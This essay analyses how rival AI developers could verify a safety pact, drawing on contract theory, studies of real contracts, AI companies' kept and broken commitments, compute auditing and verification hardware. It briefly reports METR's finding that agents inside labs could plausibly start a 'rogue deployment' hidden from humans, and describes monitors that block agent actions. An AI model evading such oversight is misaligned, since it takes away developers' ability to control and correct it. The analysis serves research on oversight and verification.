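Even in theory, these procedures can't reveal some facts. Maskin and Tirole give the example of a worker whose product comes out blue if he works and red if he shirks, although nobody cares about the color. A contract that names the color can reward work. If nobody thought of color beforehand, the parties can't use it later, because it makes no difference to what either of them wants. For North, the equivalent would be a harmless trace in its systems that shows which jobs its chips ran, and a pact would have to name that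 trace in advance.

Tirole makes a related point about past effort. If an employee's past services no longer affect anyone's future gains, no procedure can reliably reveal whether the employee performed them, because everyone has the same reasons to speak or stay silent either way. A contract can reward such services only if someone can prove they took place. By the time South complains about last year's 10%, it may be too late for any procedure to establish the truth. The exception is neglect with lasting effects. If North's low spending has left it with models that are still dangerous to South, or with a worse tool to sell, both companies still have something at stake, and a well-designed procedure could use those stakes to draw out the truth.

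## Do real contracts follow what courts can verify?

Contract theorists predict that people will tie obligations to facts they can prove and, where they can't prove the facts, give someone the right to decide. Economists have tested this by collecting signed contracts and coding their terms. Most of the contracts come from venture capital and drug research, where one side pays for work it can't properly supervise.

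### Investors and founders

Kaplan and Stromberg (2003) studied 213 investments that 14 venture capital firms made in 119 young companies between 1986 and 1999. For each investment, they recorded who held the rights to profits, votes and board seats, and which of these rights depended on later events.

Almost 73% of the investments had at least one such condition. About 17% had a condition on financial results, 9% on non-financial results such as a drug approval, and 11% on a particular action. Other conditions depended on whether the founder stayed or the company missed a payment. In one contract, the investors took voting control if earnings fell below an agreed figure. In another, they got a majority on the board if the company failed to recruit a chief executive within nine months. A judge could check the first condition against the company's accounts and the second against a calendar.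 Voting control could change hands in this way in 18% of the investments, much as Aghion and Bolton's theory suggests.

The 17% is hard to reconcile with some theories. In a 1998 model, Hart and Moore assumed that investors and founders could both see a company's output but couldn't write a contract on it, because no court could verify it. Real investors do write contracts on revenue and profit, which common accounting rules make easier. Safety spending has no accepted equivalent to those rules, so the venture capital evidence may be a better guide to what a pact could contain in ten years than to what it could contain now.

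Contracts look more like what the theory predicts where results are harder to measure. In industries with volatile share prices and heavy research spending, investors relied less on explicit targets and more on shares that the founder earned by staying in the job. Since the board can dismiss the founder, this replaces a target with the board's judgment. But investors also used explicit targets more often in companies without revenue yet, where performance should be hard to measure. Kaplan and Stromberg attribute this to incentives mattering more when investors know less about a company.

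The data also complicate the idea that decision rights replace provable terms. Investors with a majority of the votes and board seats were also more likely to set targets, so they seem to want both. A pact that gave a panel a veto would not necessarily need numerical targets any less.

The study can't show how often contracts include terms a court couldn't verify, because Kaplan and Stromberg counted only conditions they considered verifiable. Even so, a few of their examples are loosely worded. One founder earned options when enough customers had bought the product and given "positive feedback". Another contract let the investors withdraw their money until the company hired a chief executive "acceptable to VC", though a court would only need to check whether the investors had accepted the candidate.

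Kaplan and Stromberg also assumed that courts would enforce these terms and did not observe any enforcement. They got the contracts from firms they already knew, and their sample covered 59% of the financing rounds the companies had completed.

### Research that nobody can specify

A drug company that pays a small biotechnology firm for research faces a problem more like the one between North and South. The researchers may spend the money on other projects, or on questions that interest academics more than patients. In 1978 the Swiss company Ciba-Geigy signed a research agreement with ALZA, a Californian firm. The companies disagreed about ALZA's work with others and its scientists' publications. They couldn't solve the problem by contract, and ended the collaboration in 1981.

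Lerner and Malmendier (2008) analyze 580 biotechnology agreements in *Contractibility and the Design of Research Agreements*. When the parties can name a drug candidate at the start, the contract can list the experiments, and an outsider can tell whether the researchers did them. Without a candidate, almost any experiment might count as part of the project. Lerner and Malmendier predicted that drug companies would then want the right to end the agreement without giving a reason, and to take broad rights over the research if they ended it.

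An invented example shows how this right can work without a court judging the research. Suppose that focused research produces a drug worth 100 to the drug company and side discoveries worth 30 to the lab. If the lab follows its own interests instead, the drug is worth 40 and the discoveries 50, so a lab that always keeps its discoveries will follow its own interests. Now suppose the drug company can end the agreement and take everything for a fee of 10. Ending the agreement reduces the drug's value by a tenth, and the discoveries are worth half as much to the drug company as to the lab.

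| What the lab did | Drug company continues | Drug company ends the agreement | Lab's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focused research | 100 | 90 + 15 − 10 = 95 | 30, because the agreement continues |
| Its own interests | 40 | 36 + 25 − 10 = 51 | 10, because the agreement ends |

The lab now does better with focused research. The fee matters too, because without it the drug company would make 105 by dropping a lab that had done what it promised.

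Lerner and Malmendier found, as they expected, that agreements without a nameable candidate were more likely to contain this termination right. The link was strongest for labs with the least cash, as their model predicts. It was not statistically significant for labs with plenty of cash, though the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

They also tested other explanations. A drug company might want more control over an open-ended project because it contributes its own scientists, but the results were if anything stronger when they removed the agreements where this seemed likely. They argue that if uncertainty about the science were the reason, contracts would allow termination only after specified events and wouldn't transfer the rights. The data did not fit that pattern.

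This is the best evidence for the theory, because it compares research that a contract can specify with research that it can't. But it uses the lack of a drug candidate as a proxy for the lack of proof, and a termination clause doesn't show that the lab stayed focused. For a pact on open-ended safety work, the nearest equivalent would be a right to exit at a price. South could leave if it thought North was cheating, but the price would discourage it from leaving just because it had a promising product on the way.

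Two other studies fit the theory but don't test it as directly. Robinson and Stuart (2007), in *Financial contracting in biotech strategic alliances*, analyzed 125 alliance contracts for early research at small biotechnology companies. In every contract, investors paid in stages, which lets them stop if they dislike what they see. They dealt with the researchers' conflicting interests in various ways, including shares and sometimes board seats. Because every contract had staged payments, nobody can compare contracts with and without them to find out why investors pay this way. In an early draft, Robinson and Stuart explained the stages by the value of waiting to learn more, which would be a reason to pay in stages even if a court could verify everything.

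Crocker and Reynolds (1993), in *The Efficiency of Incomplete Contracts*, studied how the US Air Force and its suppliers priced aircraft engines. A contract can fix the price at the start or leave part of it for later. A detailed contract costs more to draft, while a loose one gives each side more chance to exploit the other afterwards. Crocker and Reynolds concluded that the parties chose the level of detail that kept the total cost of dealing with each other low. Reynolds (1989), in a doctoral thesis on Air Force engine contracts, examined the time until the work was due, technological uncertainty and the supplier's reputation as possible influences. None of these factors measures what a court could verify. The parties may leave a price open because haggling over an engine they may redesign isn't worthwhile, even though a price is one of the easiest things to prove in court.

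### Other reasons for the same terms

A provable term may also signal that whoever accepts it expects to meet it. A founder who expects to succeed gives up little by accepting shares that depend on hitting a target, while a founder with doubts would rather have the shares outright. Investors can therefore offer demanding terms to find out who is confident. Kaplan and Stromberg (2000), in *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World*, an earlier version of their study, noted that the contracts were also consistent with such screening theories. By the same reasoning, if North readily agrees to a large fine for missing its 20%, South learns something about North's plans at signing, whether or not anyone collects the fine. Both explanations predict provable terms, so counting such terms can't tell us which is right.

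Terms can also guide people by settling what each side feels entitled to. Hart and Moore proposed this in 2008, and Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2008) tested it in the laboratory in *Contracts as Reference Points*. Participants traded under either a rigid contract with a fixed price or a flexible one that left room to adjust the price later. Under standard assumptions the flexible contract is better, because a fixed price rules out some worthwhile trades. Yet sellers with flexible contracts more often "shaded", meaning they delivered worse performance than they could have, even though low quality cost them more, as Erlei and Reinhold point out in *To Choose or Not to Choose*. Participants frequently chose the rigid contract.

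Verifiability can't explain this choice. The contracts differed in how much room they left for disappointment. A pact that asked for "between 15% and 25%" might have the same problem. North could choose 15%, and South could feel cheated even though North had kept its word. South might then become less helpful in ways no court could examine. A flat 20% would avoid that dispute.

However, *Contracts, Reference Points, and Competition*, a later experiment by Fehr, Hart and Zehnder, found that contracts stopped working as reference points when the parties hadn't set the terms in a competitive market. A few AI developers would negotiate a pact privately, so its numbers may do less to settle expectations than the first experiment suggests.

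A term that is hard to prove can be useful as a threat. In the earlier example, South's $100 million claim was worth only $5 million to it with a 10% chance of proof. If defending the case would cost North $20 million in legal fees and exposed secrets, North expects to lose $30 million by fighting. Any settlement between $5 million and $30 million leaves both better off than a trial. South may therefore want a vague clause on "adequate safety work" in the pact even if it would probably lose in court. North would expect this and might refuse to sign. Studies that code the terms of signed contracts can't measure how often people write clauses as threats, because that would require records of threats and settlements, which companies usually keep private.

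### Did AI companies keep the promises that outsiders could check?

The AI commitments are not contracts that courts can enforce, but they allow a rough test of a related idea, that companies are more likely to keep a promise if others can tell when they break it. The most detailed study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), turned the 2023 pledges into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for all sixteen signatories using public documents released by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately, agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and settled the rest in discussion with their coauthors. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

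Here is how companies did on six of the 30 questions.

| Promise | Companies that got the point | Could an outsider tell if a company broke it? |
|---|---|---|
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 of 16 | Yes |
| Report what its models can do | 16 of 16 | Yes |
| Report its safety evaluations | 5 of 16 | Yes |
| Share non-public information with other companies | 9 of 16 | Rarely |
| Share non-public information with government | 2 of 16 | Rarely |
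| Test models for all the listed risks | 2 of 16 | Only if the company publishes its tests |

Checkable promises scored higher. Every company joined a forum, but far fewer showed that they shared anything. Part of this gap comes from the scoring method. A company got a point only if its own public documents showed that it had kept the promise, so one that shared information with a government but published nothing about it scored zero, the same as one that shared nothing. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and note that, apart from the promise of public reporting, the companies never agreed to publish such evidence.

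The same problem affects the lowest score, which is for protecting model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). Companies have good reasons not to describe their defenses. The paper's summary gives the average score as 17%, but its table gives 23%. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which gets 100% in the table although the text lists it among the eleven companies with zero.

Public reporting is a clearer test because the companies promised to publish, so a company that doesn't publish has broken its promise. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, but only five reported their safety evaluations, although outsiders could check both equally well. The obvious difference is that describing a model's abilities helps to sell it, as Wang and colleagues also suggest. Rewards for outsiders who find flaws show a similar pattern. A company has to advertise such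 a reward for it to work, so outsiders can easily see whether it exists, yet eight of the sixteen companies scored zero. On these figures, how much a promise burdens the company seems to matter at least as much as whether anyone can check it.

Wang and colleagues did not sort the promises by how easily outsiders could check them, so the comparison depends on a few questions chosen afterwards. Many of the sixteen companies don't compete at the frontier, and some build few models of their own. We also can't know what these companies would have done if they had promised nothing.

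Other scoring efforts help even less with this question. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers' published policies on 65 criteria, but these measure what a policy contains, not whether the company follows it. The Midas Project (2025), a campaign group, reported that most of the sixteen original Seoul signatories had not fully kept their promise by February 2025. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence up to June 2026, and Anthropic came first with a C+. Each expert chose how to weigh the evidence, and the grades cover safety practice in general.

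According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own if their models approached a danger line. Anyone can see when a company rewrites its policy, but that didn't stop these companies from doing so. A party to a contract normally needs the other side's consent to change it, whereas a company can revise a public promise alone.

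Individual cases suggest that a precise number isn't enough either. In August 2025, xAI published a rule against releasing any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, reports that xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9% a week later. Everyone could see the breach, but xAI answered that the rule didn't apply to a model designed for coding, and nobody had the authority to decide otherwise.

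OpenAI's dispute was about its policy's wording. In February 2026 it released a model that it rated as highly capable in cybersecurity. Critics read the policy as requiring extra safeguards against such a model acting on aims of its own. OpenAI replied that the policy was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to measure. A company that judges whether its own condition has been met is under pressure to find that it hasn't. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said that policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls.

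Gallagher's account of Anthropic comes closest to showing how enforcement changes what a company writes. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate document to comply. Gallagher describes this document as much thinner than Anthropic's voluntary policy, with risk levels but no binding measures attached to them. The detailed commitments stayed in the voluntary policy, and in February 2026 Anthropic removed its promise to pause from that policy. A contract theorist would expect a company to be careful about what it puts in the enforceable document, because a regulator might wrongly find it in breach of any commitment that is hard to judge. Anthropic may also have wanted to keep the freedom to revise its detailed policy as the technology changed.

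## Which facts about a rival's safety work can be seen, and which can be proved?

Anyone could see that xAI had broken its rule on honesty, because the score was public. But most of the facts a safety pact would depend on are internal to the companies. A rival can learn some of them by testing a company's products, hiring its staff, studying satellite images and chip sales, or reading leaks. A court or panel needs firmer evidence, such as records, an inspection or a test it can repeat.

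In the last column of the table, "seen" means that a capable rival would usually know the fact, and "provable" means that an independent outsider could establish the fact with today's tools if the company gave them access. The ratings are judgments, and the costs are rough estimates.

| Fact | How a rival might learn it | What would prove it, and the cost | How a company could fake it | Secrets that proof would expose | Status |
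|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release of a model | Using it | Public record; almost nothing | Calling a new model an update | None | Seen and provable |
| Safeguards on a released model | Attacking the product | Repeating the attack for a panel; days | Patching the hole first | How the filters work | Failures seen and provable |
| Chips owned | Satellite images, chip sales | Purchase records and a count on site; weeks | Renting chips through others | Expansion plans | Roughly seen, provable |
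| How compute is divided | New hires, guesses from products | Audited job logs; months to set up | Mislabeling jobs | Research priorities | Provable within a margin, not seen |
| A training run and its size | Leaks, estimates from prices | Job logs; weeks | Splitting the run, using outside chips | Training efficiency | Provable, not seen |
| Results of dangerous-capability tests | Published reports, testing the product | Rerunning the tests on the same model; weeks | Testing feebly | The model's strengths, hazardous details | Partly provable, rarely seen |
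| Internal use of unreleased models | Leaks, new hires | Usage logs and interviews; weeks | Leaving gaps in the logs | Coming products | Provable, not seen |
| Share of research done by AI | Company statements, new hires | No agreed measure; months of study | Choosing the tasks and the rater | Research methods | Neither |
| Security of model weights | Thefts that become public | Hired attackers, who can prove only weakness; expensive | Steering attackers toward strong defenses | The defenses themselves | Weakness provable, rarely seen |
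| Incidents | Victims, the press | Logs from the victim or the company; varies | Recording an incident as a minor fault | Little if the victim has logs | Depends on who suffers |
| Staff and money for safety | Job advertisements, online profiles | Payroll and accounts; weeks | Relabeling other work | Pay and team structure | Roughly seen, provable once defined |
| New training methods | New hires, jumps in performance | The code; expensive | Renaming or disguising the method | The method itself | Sometimes seen, hard to prove |
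| Sincerity of effort | Former colleagues | Internal messages, if they surface | Easily | Private discussions | Sometimes seen, not provable |

### Sizing a training run from outside

Outsiders can estimate how many chips a developer controls, because few firms make the chips and large numbers of them need big buildings and a lot of power. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Outsiders can also track chip sales. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, a type of AI chip, in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Together they have the computing power of 2 million H100s, an older Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit. A developer could use these estimates to tell whether a rival has roughly doubled its capacity, and an inspector could then count the chips.

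Outsiders find it much harder to estimate how much computation a single training run uses. They have to multiply the number of chips, each chip's speed, the fraction of that speed the run achieves and the run's length. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 25,000 of them running for 115 days at 40% of full speed would do about 10²⁶ operations. Someone who knows the chip's speed but overestimates each of the other three numbers by 50% will get more than three times the true total.

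In December, Anthropic released a figure that outsiders could compare with their estimates of the compute used to train Claude models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote that public estimates had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable in the world, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

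Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of training compute on the forum LessWrong, revised one the next day in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). He had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models initially took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, or about 50,000 H100s' worth of compute. He now thinks 25,000 is closer. He had based his guess partly on price, because a model's price and a plausible profit margin suggest its size, and its size suggests how much training it needed. He had also assumed that Anthropic trained with 8-bit numbers and now suspects 16-bit ones. Chips perform 8-bit operations faster, so a pact that limits operations would have to specify which kind it counts.

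Suppose a pact limited every run to 10²⁶ operations. By Nesov's first guess, Anthropic exceeded that limit three times over, but he now thinks several of the Opus 4 models were probably below it. A rival relying on the public estimates would have accused Anthropic, in good faith, of a breach that probably hadn't happened. A panel relying on the same estimates would often fine companies that had complied.

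Other frontier developers don't seem to be better informed. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that Anthropic can't see its rivals' training figures, so he can only believe that it trains more efficiently than they do, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Developers usually keep these figures secret for competitive reasons, and he accepted that publishing Anthropic's would hurt the company somewhat. The size of a frontier training run is therefore private unless the company discloses it.

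McCandlish also argued that the 10²⁶ threshold in California's SB 53 misses some capable models, and that relying on it had left an incident involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵. A pact that used 10²⁶ would miss the same models, however well an auditor checked the logs.

### Dividing the compute

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced three measures that the company wants other developers to adopt: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. This is convincing for total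 compute, since chips are physical objects whose use is recorded. But checking how the compute is allocated requires someone to decide what each job was for.

Anthropic's own figures on allocation covered one week in July. The company warned that safety research usually needs much less compute than frontier training, so the share of compute doesn't directly measure the effort going into safety, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Under a pact like North and South's, one developer could reach 20% with a few wasteful experiments while another did better safety work with 5%.

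In November, Dean and Larsen (2026) proposed a fuller system in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Each company would log every job with its owner, the chips and hours it used, and the code and data behind it. The company would then use AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs into those that make models more capable and those that don't. About every two weeks, it would publish the totals and descriptions of perhaps thirty randomly chosen projects from the second group, and an outside auditor would check them. Work that makes a model both safer and more capable would count as capabilities work, a strict rule that removes the temptation to call every improvement a safety measure.

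Dean and Larsen concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic version. Two of their main worries are that a company could run jobs on outside chips that never enter the log, or misclassify capabilities work. With further safeguards, they think auditors could hold the error to about 6%. If they mean six points of a company's total compute, an auditor who found North at 10% could be confident that the true figure was no more than 16%, well short of the promised 20%. If the auditor found 15%, the true figure could be as high as 21%, so South couldn't prove a breach. The pact could ask for 20% and fine North only if the audited figure fell below 14%, but North could then aim for a little over 14%.

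### When nobody knows the answer

The share of research that AI performs is harder still to establish, because even the company may not know it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* notes that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this takes evidence from inside the companies. For its September measure, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude studied how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude rated each on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. On this scale, AI led about 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90%.

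The method is careful, but a different sample or rater might give a different number. If a pact capped the share at 30%, a company would have good reason to make a person sign off on each plan, so that people appeared to lead work that AI was still doing. A rival that had hired some of the staff would hardly know more. In a March poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the typical respondent thought that AI had raised their output about fourfold, and Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR (2026) found that another staff survey, which Anthropic cited in a February risk report, was weak evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions.

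METR then tried to measure for itself how fast Anthropic was improving its models, and published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. That comes to roughly half a year of one person's work, a small effort compared with the stakes of a pact.

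METR's main estimate was that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4.

The cause of the acceleration is even more open to dispute. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, put the share below half. He argued that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy them more compute for experiments, and that the extra compute accounts for some of the acceleration. In his formula, progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, so doubling labor alone raises the pace by 46%, while doubling both raises it by 100%.

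The cause of faster progress matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic reaches it when AI is a plausible cause and progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had seen only the public version of the assessment, concluded that Anthropic had already met it.

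The public learned less than METR did. Anthropic's August risk report described the speed-up from AI as substantial but short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2x, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but still considered a speed-up above 2x plausible. METR calculated 1.97x from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold.

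An evaluator with inside access could show that the public wording left out something important, but not whether the true figure was above or below two. METR reported that both its staff and Anthropic's researchers were significantly uncertain about how to interpret much of the evidence. Contract theorists usually assume that at least one party knows the state of the world, but here nobody does. If a pact required developers to slow down once AI doubled the pace of research, two honest companies with the same documents could disagree about whether they had to slow down yet.

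### Facts that only an auditor sees

Textbook models treat verifiable facts as a subset of observable ones, because the parties are closest to events and a court learns at most what they can show it. This fits a buyer and a seller who inspect the same machine. But rival AI developers see little of each other's work directly, and an auditor inside one of them may know things the other will never learn.

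Unreleased models are the clearest example. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Kaplan's charts of Anthropic's progress included three internal models, dated August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. OpenAI had published a similar curve two weeks earlier that ended with an unreleased model of its own. Before these publications, a rival would have depended on rumors. METR had already used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and had non-public information about how the companies used them, according to its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without human knowledge. No rival could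 have established that by testing released products.

An unseen breach weakens the remedies that depend on a rival noticing it. In the earlier example, South could leave the pact once North cut its safety spending from 5 to 2. If South doesn't know about the cut, it keeps spending 5 and ends up with 3.5, when it could have had 8 by leaving. A right to leave would therefore have to be triggered by an auditor's finding. The auditor would also have to investigate without waiting for a complaint, since South wouldn't know it had reason to make one. In an ordinary contract dispute, by contrast, the injured party can gather evidence and decide whether to sue.

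The auditor doesn't have to tell South what it saw. It could certify only that North's share was above 20%, which would satisfy Bull and Watson and reveal little about North's research, but South would have to rely on the auditor's honesty and skill. METR's assessment came close to this arrangement. METR shared its highest-level conclusions freely, while Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers.

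### What rivals know but can't show

Safeguards on a released model are fairly easy to test, because a rival can buy access and try to get around them. If an attack works, a panel can repeat it, though the rival should save complete transcripts in case the company fixes the flaw before the panel meets. If every attack fails, the safeguards may be good or the attackers may have missed a way around them, so outsiders can disprove a promise that "nobody can get around our safeguards" but can never confirm it.

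The security of model weights is also hard to prove. If hired attackers get in, they have proved a weakness, but a detailed account of how they did it would help real thieves. If they fail, another team might still succeed. A careful thief may also leave no trace, so even the company may not know that it has broken a promise to keep its weights safe.

It is hard to prove that a rival used a new training method, because the evidence would reveal the method. An engineer who moves from North to South may know exactly which method North uses. A sharp fall in North's pretraining loss would also suggest that it had found something new, which is why developers have treated their loss curves as among their most sensitive data. But to prove that North used a forbidden method, South would need North's code, and South's experts would then learn the method. A neutral expert could read the code for both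 sides if the pact described the method well enough for the expert to recognize it.

A developer may have excellent records of incidents but a poor definition of what counts as one. IT之家's September report describes how Anthropic monitors its own AI agents. One system checks actions before the agents take them. In August it reviewed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000. Another system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 conversations a week, of which about 50 go to a person. If Anthropic had promised its rivals to report every "incident", it might owe them more than 20,000 reports a month, about 200 or none, depending on the definition. If an incident harmed an outsider with its own logs, at least that case would be undisputed.

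A similar gap affects spending on staff. An accountant can total a safety team's salaries in a few weeks, but can't easily say whether an engineer who makes a model more reliable counts as safety staff. A company can also relabel whole teams as safety staff without changing what anyone does.

Sincerity may be the hardest fact to prove. Suppose North promises to test its models for skills that would help someone build a biological weapon. It gives the job to two junior employees, who try a few obvious questions and report that they found nothing. North's file may look just like that of a company that searched hard and found nothing, and under Bull and Watson's rule a contract can't treat the two differently. South may have heard from a former North employee that nobody wanted to find a problem, but that would be of little use in court. Probably only managers' emails about the matter would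 settle it, and North holds those.

### Technology that could supply proof

Researchers have studied ways to check promises about AI without exposing the work behind them, mostly for treaties between governments. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates when the main methods would be ready. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, assesses which agreements governments could verify today and which they could verify after five years of serious work.

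| Method | What it could prove | When | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews and whistleblower programs | Many facts, including internal use and weak effort | Now | Legal protection for staff |
| Inspectors and cameras in data centers | Chips owned, and that they stay put | Now | Access to sites, control of chip smuggling |
| Confidential computing | That a test ran on the right model | Basic versions now or soon | Chips that resist tampering, code both sides approve |
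| A secure processor beside each chip | Which jobs the chips run | Under two years to design and test, then installation | Tamper-proof enclosures on existing chips |
| A neutral data center that reruns jobs | That a company's job log is true | Years | A site that every party trusts |

Confidential computing protects data while a chip is working on it. North's model and the evaluator's test questions go into a sealed part of the chip, which runs only code that both sides have approved. The evaluator doesn't see the model, and North doesn't see the questions. The evaluator must also confirm that the tested model is the one North deploys, because North could submit a weaker one. Together, these measures would make test results easier to prove. They wouldn't help prove sincerity, because sealing the chip doesn't make a weak test more rigorous, and Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of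 testing models is at an early stage.

A secure processor beside the AI chip would check the job logs by saving snapshots of the chip's memory and comparing them with the job the company had declared. An enclosure could destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could fit one version to existing chips, so developers wouldn't have to wait for new hardware.

Without such processors, a verifier can still check a log by rerunning some of the declared jobs in a data center that both sides trust and comparing the results. Harack and colleagues favor combining such a data center with special verification hardware. They think governments can't yet verify compliance with rules about what data centers compute but probably could within five years if they tried hard. They also think governments can already verify an agreement to share knowledge about AI risks, as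 long as the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse.

A pact between companies might be able to use some of these methods sooner. Both reports assume that the cheater is a government with large resources. If a company broke into its own secure chips, its employees might report it and a regulator could punish it. But developers rent much of their compute, so a pact would need the cooperation of cloud companies that haven't signed it.

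The usual way to rule out a forbidden training run is to account for a company's chip-hours and show that too few unexplained hours remain for such a run. This looks very demanding given Anthropic's December figure. At the speeds assumed earlier, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million H100-hours. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s has almost 8.8 billion hours a year, so the run would use less than 1% of them. An audit with an error of 6% would leave room for seven hidden runs of that size. Log audits like those Dean and Larsen propose could therefore support a promise about shares of compute long before they could support a cap on individual runs, because a cap would require auditors to account for more than 99% of the hours.

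In his LessWrong post, backslashN worried that more efficient training threatened most proposals that rely on monitoring compute, since small unmonitored clusters might soon be enough to build dangerous models. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. He estimated that even if new methods have made training three times as efficient, a developer would still need about 10²⁶ operations to match Fable 5.0, and more to match Fable 5.2. Harack and colleagues had made the pessimistic assumptions that algorithms would improve quickly and that developers could spread one run over many sites, and they concluded that inspectors would have to cover small data centers as well as large ones.

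## How often must someone inspect, and how large must the penalty be?

An auditor could establish North's safety share, but the audit would cost money. Economists study contracts that depend on such facts under the name costly state verification. The parties must agree in advance which reports to accept, which to check, and what happens to a company that lied.

### Which reports to check

Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979) sets out the basic model. One party has an income that only it can see. The other can learn the amount only through an inspection, which costs money and always reveals the truth. Without an inspection, the payment must be the same whatever the income, because otherwise the informed party would always claim the income with the smallest payment. Townsend showed that the best contract of this type calls for an inspection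 only when income falls below a threshold. Insurance with a deductible works like this, since nobody investigates a loss too small to claim.

Gale and Hellwig (1985), in *Incentive-Compatible Debt Contracts*, showed that lending follows the same pattern. Suppose a borrower owes 50 and the project returns either 100 or 40. If it returns 100, the borrower pays 50 and the lender does not inspect. If it returns 40, the borrower defaults, and the lender spends 6 on an inspection and takes the remaining 34. A borrower who has 100 but claims to have 40 loses everything. Attar and Campioni, in *Costly State Verification and Debt Contracts*, go through the proof and explain why the lender takes all that is left after a default. Recovering more from bad projects lets the lender ask for a smaller fixed repayment, so fewer borrowers default and the lender needs fewer inspections.

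A safety pact can't copy this arrangement directly, because a borrower who reports good results has to pay the lender, whereas North can report that it spent 20% on safety without handing over anything. If South accepted that report and checked only admissions of underspending, North would always report 20%. The reports worth checking are the ones that save the reporter money, which are claims of low income in lending and claims of compliance in a pact.

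A pact could work more like debt if each company delivered a fixed number of chip-hours every quarter to a shared safety laboratory. The laboratory would count what arrived, and auditors would inspect a company's books only if the company said it couldn't deliver. This would suit research that can happen anywhere, but not the safeguards a company builds into its own models.

### Checking at random

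Townsend also found that inspecting every default wastes money. In the loan example, an honest borrower with 100 keeps 50. One who falsely claims to have 40 hands over 40, then keeps 60 if the lender doesn't inspect and nothing if it does. If the lender inspects with probability x, a liar keeps 60(1 − x) on average, which is no more than 50 once x reaches one sixth. The lender can therefore inspect one default in six at random and spend an average of 1 per default instead of 6.

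*Samurai Accountant* (Border and Sobel, 1987) studies a principal who wants to collect money from someone of unknown wealth. In the efficient schemes, the richer someone claims to be, the more they pay and the less likely they are to be audited. Audits are random, and people who are audited get some money back. *Tight Samurai Accountant* (Kattwinkel and Preusser, 2025) reaches the same conclusions with a stricter test of which schemes are worth considering.

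Mookherjee and Png reached similar conclusions in 1989 for people who dislike risk. According to Attar and Campioni, the best scheme never inspects a report with certainty, provided that it always leaves the person with something. It rewards anyone found truthful on inspection, and it does not inspect the reports that carry the highest payment.

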